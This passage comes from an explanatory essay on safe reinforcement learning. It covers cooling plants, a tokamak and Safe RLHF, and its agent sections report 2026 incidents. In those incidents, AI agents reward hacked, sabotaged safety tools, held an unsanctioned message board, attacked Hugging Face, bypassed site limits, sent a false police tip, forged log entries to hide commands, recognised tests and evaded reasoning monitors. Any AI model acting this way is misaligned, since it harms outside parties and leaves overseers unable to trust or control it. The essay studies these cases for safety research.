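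Exploration was important because the old controller followed fixed rules. Its records varied too little to show what each setting did, so the networks learned to ignore the actions. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the learned policy, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Sepsis researchers have the same gap in their records but cannot fill it by trying out treatments.

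The plant produced data from only 288 decisions a day. At that rate, the 10 million steps used to train the simplest robot in Safety Gym would take 95 years.

### How the operators kept control

The first safeguard was a set of limits on actions. Luo and colleagues wrote 59 limits with Trane and the facility managers, and the software never proposes an action that breaks one. DeepMind also restricted its data centre system to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings.

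The 24 limits on later sensor readings are weaker because they depend on forecasts. In one of the two experiments, the learned policy met them about as often as the old controller, and both sometimes broke them. The researchers had found it very hard to get specific penalty values for violations, and a designer has the same difficulty with the robot and the vase.

The plant's control system then checks each action. In the commercial buildings, it could modify an unsafe action before passing it to the equipment. At Google, the local system has its own limits, so each action must pass two separate checks.

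If the policy breaks a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or the software finds no permitted action, the old controller takes over automatically. Google's system avoids a sudden jump in the settings during this change. Operators can also take over at any time. In the commercial buildings, Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before the learned policy could resume.

Very little of this came from safe reinforcement learning research. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, and seven of them would suit any new controller: monitoring, automatic fallback, smooth transfer, double checking, constant communication with the plant, backup rules and human override. The eighth, estimating uncertainty, is specific to a learned system. Luo and colleagues state their problem as maximizing reward under constraints, but they use neither a Lagrangian method nor CPO. Their review of related work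 covers building control, learning from stored data and exploration, but has no section on safe reinforcement learning. The experiments are good evidence that engineers can make a learned policy safe enough for a suitable plant, but little evidence about whether the methods tested in Safety Gym work.

The engineering also took considerable effort. Facility managers could easily recognize a violation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted, leaving no permitted action, and others banned things the old controller did routinely. The researchers had to find these cases and correct them with Trane.

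### Nine obstacles, and which ones concern safety

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. All nine arose in some form in the commercial cooling project.

| Obstacle | Concerns safety or the expense of data? | Example from the commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of an older policy | Both | The old controller's records varied too little |
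| Learning on the real system from few samples | Both | 288 decisions a day |
| Many sensor readings and possible actions | Neither directly | 50 readings and 12 settings |
| Constraints that the policy should rarely or never break | Safety | 83 limits |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Neither directly | Sensors drift and chillers get dirty |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Partly safety | Nobody could put a number on a violation |
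| Operators who want explanations | Neither directly | Managers found a fixed forecast period easier to understand |
| Decisions against the clock | Neither directly | The system had one minute to choose |
| Delayed effects | Neither directly | Balancing the use of different chillers takes weeks |

Five of the nine obstacles would remain even if failures were harmless and data were unlimited. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), an expanded version of the study, recreated eight of the nine in simulation. Two leading model-free methods failed quickly when several obstacles occurred together, even though each was mild. Standard methods therefore also struggle outside the simulator, so the gap between them and safe methods looks smaller in practice than on benchmarks.

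According to both versions, records of a well-run plant contain few safety violations. The later version also contains a warning that a policy without information about the constraints may, like Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft agents, rely on its safeguard instead of learning to avoid violations. The cooling system reduces this risk by forecasting violations itself.

### A fusion reactor controlled by a policy from a simulator

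A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion power research that holds plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a magnetic field. The plasma moves far too fast to control with one decision every five minutes. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second on TCV, a Swiss research tokamak.

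All the learning took place in a simulator. The team used a model-free method that reuses stored experience and ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel. Training generally took one to three days. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the learned policy, which made no random moves and did not learn further. In a test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the machine for a fifth of a second.

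This worked because physicists know the main equations. The currents in the coils follow circuit laws, and the plasma's shape follows from the balance between magnetic force and pressure. Only a few quantities were uncertain, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, and earlier experiments had shown how much they vary. The team randomized these quantities during training, as OpenAI did for its robot hand, and added realistic delays and sensor noise. A cooling plant obeys known physics too, but its behaviour also depends on dirt, drifting sensors and the people in the building, and each site would need its own model.

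The team also knew some of the conditions under which the simulator was wrong. Training episodes ended with a large penalty whenever the plasma reached one of them or exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. On the real machine, for example, the power supplies could get stuck at zero when a current changed direction, so the researchers penalized currents near zero in training, and the policy learned to raise the voltage during the change. The team could tell in advance, at least in part, where its model had to be right, which Recht doubted engineers can usually do. Fixed penalties were enough, without a special safe learning method.

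Learning from past experiments would have been harder, because they contain little or no data on new plasma shapes. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) also uses simulations, but reconstructs each one from an individual experiment. A policy trained on one reconstruction controlled the plasma's height in three others without retuning, and the researchers then tested their controller on the machine.

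### Newer results from a data centre and a factory

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a commercial data centre's operating records, without a simulator or exploration, then used it to control the fans and water valves of the cooling units. Because the records were limited, they built knowledge of the room's layout and a basic symmetry of physics into the neural network. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limits.

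Their reward subtracts a weighted penalty for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air:

ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

The penalty is about 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5.0 at five degrees above it, so the policy starts losing reward before a violation occurs. The 2,000 hours without a violation are encouraging, but by the 3/p rule they exclude only violation rates above about one every four weeks, even assuming the policy never changed.

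The result was less favourable in a factory heating network. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a policy that was trained with PPO in a detailed simulator and then ran a research factory's boiler, generators and heat storage. The old controller took over whenever the buffer tank's temperature left its permitted range.

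| | Simulation, 90 days: old controller | Simulation: learned policy | Real factory, 3 days: old controller | Real factory: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expense (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The policy did worse on both measures in the factory after doing better on both in simulation, even though the team had calibrated the simulator with real data and its energy totals were within about 6% of measurements over two days. The factory test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small difference in expense means little. These limitations are less likely to explain the temperature shortfall. The fallback kept the plant running but could not make the policy perform well.

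### What made these experiments affordable

The cooling experiments had several advantages over experiments with robots that work among people. Temperatures change slowly enough for software to check every action and for a person to step in. Brief constraint violations are often tolerable, and a proven controller can take over. Most of the sensors and meters were already in place, and the owner benefits from every successful day because cooling accounts for roughly 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use. Conditions in the tokamak change much faster, but those experiments had a trustworthy simulator, used a conventional controller at the start, and left the learned policy in charge for only about a second.

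Developers can also delay some of the risk by deploying a policy in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes moving from simulation to hardware tests, then to a "shadow mode" that only logs the policy's decisions, and finally to supervised control of less critical equipment. Shadow mode is harmless, but its logs, like hospital records, cannot show what effects the policy's own actions would have had.

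Comparing methods on real plants was still impractical. Luo and colleagues made eight changes to cope with real conditions, but could not measure how much any of them helped. Testing each change separately for three months would have taken two years on one plant, while the weather and equipment kept changing. Zhan and colleagues ran their comparisons in a small test room with 22 servers, because constraint violations are unacceptable in a production data centre. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

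Labour makes experiments expensive even where the danger is small. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a test of home heating and cooling. A doctoral student spent about 190 working days setting up the first advanced controller, which used predictive control. The reinforcement learning controller that followed reused infrastructure from that work, which saved about 150 days. Failures in outside data services and measuring equipment still interrupted it five times, and about a week of operation was lost.

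## Language-model agents: cheap practice tasks and risky live tests

Installing a new controller in a building can take months, but developers of language models can copy a training task in seconds if it consists only of software. A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, and reinforcement learning has become a standard step in training it. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model. An episode can be a single answer or a long series of steps by an agent, which here means a language model that can run programs, search the web or fill in forms.

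The reward comes from people, from a learned scorer or from an automatic test. People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they compare only a sample. Researchers show them two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score R that fits those choices:

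probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 88%. The reward model then scores new answers automatically, and PPO or a similar method makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many coding tasks don't need a reward model, because the developer can run tests on the finished program and reward the agent if it passes.

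### What a copy leaves out

A program normally behaves the same in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer, as it does on a customer's machine, provided the files and settings match. Developers don't have to estimate mass or friction, as they do when simulating a robot. If an agent deletes every file in the sandbox, the developer restores them and starts again. Sandboxes are also cheap enough to run in huge numbers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments in July 2026. By comparison, Google used seven robot arms for QT-Opt.

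Harmful behavior learned in a sandbox can still cause problems later. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 study of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments from the development of its language model, Claude. The model also began to sabotage safety tools, although it had not been trained to do so.

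A practice copy is incomplete when the task involves someone else's computer. A developer can reproduce a website's pages, but usually not the database behind them or the staff who read visitors' submissions. The copy may also fail. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

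Users are harder to simulate than websites. A reward model in effect simulates human judgement, but only at the moment when someone reads an answer. Some harms take much longer to develop. Ray and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a recommendation system that exposes users to extremist content. Researchers can use a sandbox to see what the system recommends, but not to measure how six months of those recommendations would affect a user's beliefs.

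### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models almost unchanged. They wanted a model that gives useful answers but not harmful ones. These aims conflict because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, like the robot that stands still to protect the vase.

Ordinary RLHF asks people for one overall preference. Dai and colleagues asked them to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that its score C is above zero for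 harmful answers and below zero for safe ones. The training problem is then:

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ −m

Here m is a safety margin that the researchers choose. They solved the problem with a Lagrangian method.

They originally wanted C to be at most zero for every answer to every prompt, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required it only of the average. This has the same weakness as the cost limit in Safety Gym, because a good average can hide a few very harmful answers.

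Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and put it through three rounds of collecting answers, labelling them, training the two scorers and updating the model. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, many of which they had chosen to provoke harm, the share of answers that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

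The model improved on both measures, whereas the robots trained with Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym lost most of their reward. This comparison favors Safe RLHF, because Safety Gym's baseline was an agent fully trained for reward, while Safe RLHF's baseline, Alpaca, had not been through RLHF. A fairer test compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF, which uses a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less.

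Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting cost with a fixed weight, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the Lagrangian method. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. The results agree with the SafeLife finding that a designer may search a wide range of penalties without finding a good one.

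The project also provides some evidence that people can teach "do" and "don't" more easily when the two are separate, an idea Ray and colleagues had left untested. Labellers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. This suggests that separate questions are clearer, but the experiment didn't measure whether they reduce the amount of human data needed.

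Learned cost models also make mistakes. The cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 86% in the third. Prompts from the researchers' own attacks may have made the later answers harder to judge. Still, the model covered 14 kinds of harm, whereas a hand-written cost function can omit a danger altogether.

Labour was the main obstacle. Each prompt received three to six answers, which gives 3 to 15 pairs to compare, and Dai and colleagues describe the expense as substantial. Danger was a much smaller obstacle, because harmful answers reached only the scoring networks and paid labellers during training. It therefore mattered little that Lagrangian methods tolerate violations until the policy improves. The method handled only single questions and answers, not long conversations or actions on the internet.

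### Guarantees, and safety during training

Several later papers add proofs to this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its safety constraint and proposes constraints meant to hold with high confidence.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as continuing indefinitely. Its two algorithms learn from human comparisons without a reward model. The paper proves that they converge on the best solution and that the number of comparisons they need grows only polynomially as the required accuracy increases.

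One way to improve a policy without a reward model is to make small random changes to it, run the altered versions, and ask people to compare the results. This can create a new danger, because an altered version may be harmful even when the main policy is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to meet all the harmlessness constraints. Its method draws on interior-point optimization, which approaches a limit only from the permitted side, and the paper proves that the requirement holds with high probability.

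Safety during training, the stricter of the two conditions that Zhao and colleagues distinguished for robots, also applies to language models. It matters little while only labellers see a model's drafts, but becomes very important if the model interacts with the public or acts on the internet during training.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The clearest evidence of real harm comes from a test OpenAI ran in early July 2026. It ran its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them set up or joined an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and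 data.

Faults in the test contributed to this. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually working on those. A broken task in Atari would have wasted only some computing time. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already produce the hidden data, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

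Finding out what happened was expensive too. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices for six days. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and received about 1,300 transcripts, full records of what an agent wrote and did. This works out to roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for other analysis and experiments. There was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent being studied had created false entries to disguise the commands it ran. METR saw only small-scale cases of this, but it is a measurement problem that Safety Gym did not have, since its robots could not edit their own cost records.

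The message board also makes test results harder to interpret, because the rule that a tester needs about 3/p clean trials assumes that the trials are independent. Trials are not independent when agents exchange information between them. OpenAI found the same problem in training, where agents in separate runs read each other's notes through an internal system and used them to improve their answers. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, reports OpenAI's view that such communication can invalidate the assumption of independence in both training and evaluation.

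Companies in other industries also test unfinished products, but any damage usually stays on their own premises. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the attack to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

### Anthropic's incidents and the loss of live tests

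Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the connection was real. Actions that would have been acceptable in a sandbox therefore affected real systems.

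The search for these cases shows that rare accidents can be hard to count even after they have happened. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which agents also had internet access, and found the fourth case, from January, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access or similar warnings, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because fewer than 2% of the transcripts passed the filter, and an agent without internet access could not have caused such an accident.

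In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude models had submitted forms, run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In the best-known case, a model producing example content sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The department's system marked the tip as spam. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted the tip on July 18 and Anthropic found it on September 28, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

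A performance score, like an Atari score, would miss such a case, because the agent gets the same reward for filling in a form whether or not anybody receives the form.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. It also dropped some public tests or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. OpenAI had already switched off live internet access during training after agents uploaded a spreadsheet to a public service to share it, Mediafax reports. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, began building new limits on internet access for its own security tests (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). For a time, then,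 the main obstacle to realistic testing was that developers could not run tests on the live internet.

The new safeguards resemble the Blocker from the Atari experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's blocking tools stopped all of the October cases when the company tested the tools on them. Passing that test is necessary, but it used cases that were already known, and in Road Runner the Blocker missed situations that differed from its training data.

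### When a model recognises the test

Moving tests offline protects bystanders, but it can make the tests easier to recognise as tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model takes an improper action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is then

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%,

or a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise without moving it closer to 1%. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean results would be compatible with any failure rate in real use. The rare failures of driverless cars are expensive to measure, but enough miles will eventually reveal them. Here, additional trials don't help unless they are also more realistic.

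OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, records more signs of evaluation awareness than there were in GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether it behaves as its developers intend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes equal scores as a sign of worse alignment. He may be right, but equal scores could also mean equal behaviour, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The card also reports that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Researchers often detect evaluation awareness by reading that reasoning, so this is a further difficulty.

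An experiment on an earlier model gives more direct evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly objected to being tested or refused to answer in about 13% of cases. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

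Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models, even though they understated the rate.

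After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

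The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as a test. Researchers may therefore have to rebuild a safety test for each new model, whereas they could use the same Atari games for years. The most realistic tests would use live websites, but both companies have restricted such tests.

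### The forecast of 2019

Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that reinforcement learning would move from simulators into the real world, because simulators could not reproduce very complex systems or how people interact with AI. They expected this shift to make safe exploration a central problem.

Ray and colleagues were right about where simulation would fall short. Language models now learn from human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and Safe RLHF learned its cost function from people, as Ray and colleagues had said was possible. Some agents also had live internet access during training, and agents took actions that affected outsiders in both training and testing. Developers have begun to record unsafe behaviour throughout training, which was the purpose of Safety Gym's cost rate. OpenAI, for example, counted working notes in which a model wrote instructions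 to itself to hide mistakes or other misconduct. According to Mediafax, these made up 2.15% of the monitored notes from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra.

Developers did not move training wholesale into the real world, because reward models let them collect a limited number of human judgements and then train on automatic scores, and because software tasks turned out to be easy to copy. When agents with live access caused harm, OpenAI and Anthropic cut the access instead of training the agents to explore the internet safely. OpenAI also paused some model development in August 2026, partly to make sure it could monitor its models (CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*). Anthropic did change its training as well, by removing or repairing tasks that had rewarded its models for getting around restrictions on their tools.

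## Is there a lag, and what else could explain it?

Safe reinforcement learning could lag behind the rest of the field in the number of papers, in what its methods can do, or in how much people use them. The number of papers is the easiest of these to measure. Several groups have counted papers on reinforcement learning or on AI safety, but none gives a yearly figure for the overlap between the two.

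### The published counts

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorts 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by topic. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, from 2,445 papers to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. To keep pace with reinforcement learning as a whole, safe reinforcement learning would have needed almost nine times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. We can't tell from the study whether it did, because all branches of reinforcement learning are counted together.

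Estimates of safety's share of AI research differ widely. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner and Acharya (2022) found eight groups of papers, linked by citations, that dealt largely with safety. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later trained a classifier to identify safety articles, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 of them from 2018 to 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to assess the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three of the main conferences.

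| Estimate | Research covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI papers in CSET's map of science, 2021 | Under 1% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019 | 0.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two of the same conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |

ETO has since extended its data to 2024 without restating the share, but its other figures allow a rough calculation. ETO's *AI safety* statistics page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all. Safety's share would then be close to 3%.

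These percentages don't form a trend, because each group defined safety differently. They are also weak evidence about safe reinforcement learning. The language model sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subject areas, none of which is safe reinforcement learning. Toner and Acharya used "safe exploration" as a search term, but none of their eight groups centred on it. By contrast, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that safe reinforcement learning formed one of four main clusters. Because the three surveys categorise the topic so differently, their counts cannot show whether it has fallen behind in volume.

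### What a keyword search misses

A better count would start with a search for "safe reinforcement learning" among all papers on reinforcement learning. This search would miss papers that use other terms, such as "constrained", "risk-sensitive" or "chance constraint". It would probably also miss Luo and colleagues' work on commercial cooling, whose title doesn't mention safety. The choice of label affects even the count for reinforcement learning as a whole. Khanbayov and Kurban's total of 1,202 papers for 2025 includes sub-topics, and only about 595 of them fall under the plain label "reinforcement learning".

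Changes in vocabulary can also look like growth. Suppose researchers write 100 relevant papers every year, but the share using the field's standard name rises from 40% to 80%. A keyword search for that name would find twice as many papers, even though the field hadn't grown.

The meaning of "reinforcement learning" has changed too. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which tracks trends in AI papers, found that reinforcement learning had become the leading topic by mid-2025, partly because of a method that has a language model write several answers to a question and reinforces the above-average ones. If 100 of 1,000 reinforcement learning papers concern safety and language-model researchers add another 1,000 on other topics, safety's share falls from 10% to 5% even though the number of safety papers hasn't changed.

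Some counts also filter out the kind of paper common in safe reinforcement learning. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, articles whose main evidence is benchmark gains are less likely to qualify as safety research. A paper on a new Lagrangian method that scores better on Safety-Gymnasium might therefore not be counted.

The benchmark results are better evidence of a lag than the counts of published papers. For example, with Safety-Gymnasium's four-legged robot, constrained methods got almost no reward on the harder goal task, where PPO did well. Safe methods fall behind even in simulators, where a crash does no damage, so there must be causes other than the expense and danger of physical trials. If those were the main cause, the lag should appear mostly on physical machines.

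### Seven definitions of a safe policy

One possible cause is that researchers mean different things by "safe", so their results don't build on one another. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) report that a 2015 survey by García and Fernández sorted the field's goals into four groups: meeting a constraint, improving the worst case, reducing risk, and others. Wachi and colleagues found seven common definitions within the first group alone.

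A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Robot A enters a forbidden circle in one episode out of ten and stays there from step 40 through step 49. Robot B cuts across the edge of the circle in every episode, at steps 40 and 41. Each step inside the circle has a cost of 1.

| Requirement | Example limit | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 1.5 | Passes (1) | Fails (2) |
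| Average number of steps in forbidden states | 1.5 | Passes (1) | Fails (2) |
| Probability of ever entering a forbidden state | 20% | Passes (10%) | Fails (100%) |
| Average cost at each separate step | 0.15 | Passes (0.1 at most) | Fails (1) |
| Total cost in every single episode | 2 | Fails (10) | Passes (2) |
| Cost at every step of every episode, same limit throughout | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Cost at every step of every episode, limit varies by step | 1 at steps 40 and 41, otherwise 0 | Fails | Passes |

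Two laboratories could test the same robots and publish opposite rankings, each correct by its own definition of safety. Gu and colleagues also list broader definitions, one of which requires that an agent always be able to return to any state it has visited. An agent that breaks a vase is unsafe by that definition.

Results sometimes carry over from one definition to another. Wachi and colleagues prove that the common problems can all be converted into, or cautiously approximated by, two general ones. For example, the probability of ever entering a forbidden state is never higher than the average number of forbidden steps, so a method that keeps the average below 0.2 keeps the probability below 20%. But the approximation can be too strict. Robot A easily meets the 20% requirement, yet its average of 1 is five times the 0.2 limit.

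Conflicting definitions of safety don't seem to be the main problem, because a shared definition didn't close the gap on the four-legged robot. Safety Gym introduced a limit on average cost in 2019 and its successors kept it, but the gap was still there four years later. Rankings under that definition also still changed with the code and settings. Definitions are a bigger obstacle for physical robots, where one laboratory counts human interventions, another measures the energy lost in collisions, and no formula converts one into the other.

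### Control theory

Another possibility is that much of the work exists under a different name. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines, from thermostats to aircraft, has safety methods much older than safe reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues discuss a survey by Brunke and colleagues (2021) that brings the two fields together and distinguishes three strengths of constraint: soft ones, which the system may break with a penalty; probabilistic ones, which must hold with a chosen probability; and hard ones, which must always hold.

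Control engineers can often prove that a system is safe without running it. One tool is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. If a controller makes a pendulum's energy fall whenever it is moving, the pendulum must eventually settle, and an engineer can show this from the equations of motion. In robust control, engineers design a controller to work despite a stated amount of error in those equations.

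Control theory overlaps heavily with safe reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues note that control theorists in particular have studied limits on the probability of a violation, and that safety requirements that apply at every step are closely related to control barrier functions. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the safe reinforcement learning cluster includes considerable work on controlling physical systems. Safety at the cooling plants and the tokamak also depended mainly on established engineering.

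This helps explain why a search by name finds few successes. It doesn't explain the poor benchmark results of model-free methods, because a control-theory proof usually needs a model. For example, one method that Wachi and colleagues cite assumes that the machine follows known linear equations. Model-free learning is attractive for tasks where nobody has such equations, such as guiding a humanoid by camera through an unfamiliar kitchen.

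If control theory had already solved most of the problem, safe systems should be common where the equations are known and rare elsewhere. The tokamak and the contact-rich robot tasks fit this pattern. But we would expect the same pattern if the expense of experiments explained the lag, because known equations also make an accurate simulator possible, so these cases can't separate the two explanations.

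### Tools and incentives

Researchers may also neglect safety because other work is easier to do and publish. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. PPO, the usual choice for training robots in simulators, is a good example.

Khanbayov and Kurban's figures show how quickly researchers can change direction. Fewer than 340 papers a year had language models among their keywords until 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Reinforcement learning had no comparable jump, though its growth picked up in 2024 and 2025, when language-model developers were adopting it. This timing fits the idea that research follows usable tools, but the paper counts can't show why individual researchers changed topics.

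The five-year wait for CRAX is more specific evidence. Moving safety tasks to graphics chips involved no danger, so low priority is a plausible reason for the delay. If tools are the main constraint, the number and quality of safe methods should rise noticeably within a few years of CRAX's release, even if physical robots remain as expensive, but it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

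There is less evidence that the field punishes safety work. ETO finds that the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers can raise an average, and ETO defines safety very broadly, but these figures don't suggest that safety papers go unread. Most of the recent growth in safety papers comes from outside the dedicated safety community. Five of the nine safety papers that the language model found for 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Many researchers evidently consider safety worth publishing on, though not necessarily safe reinforcement learning.

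Benchmarks may also have influenced which safety problems people choose. Toner and Acharya hypothesize that the prestige of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a neural network, may have drawn attention away from related problems. Safe exploration could be one of those problems, since they included it in their search terms for the same area.

### The turn to learning goals from people

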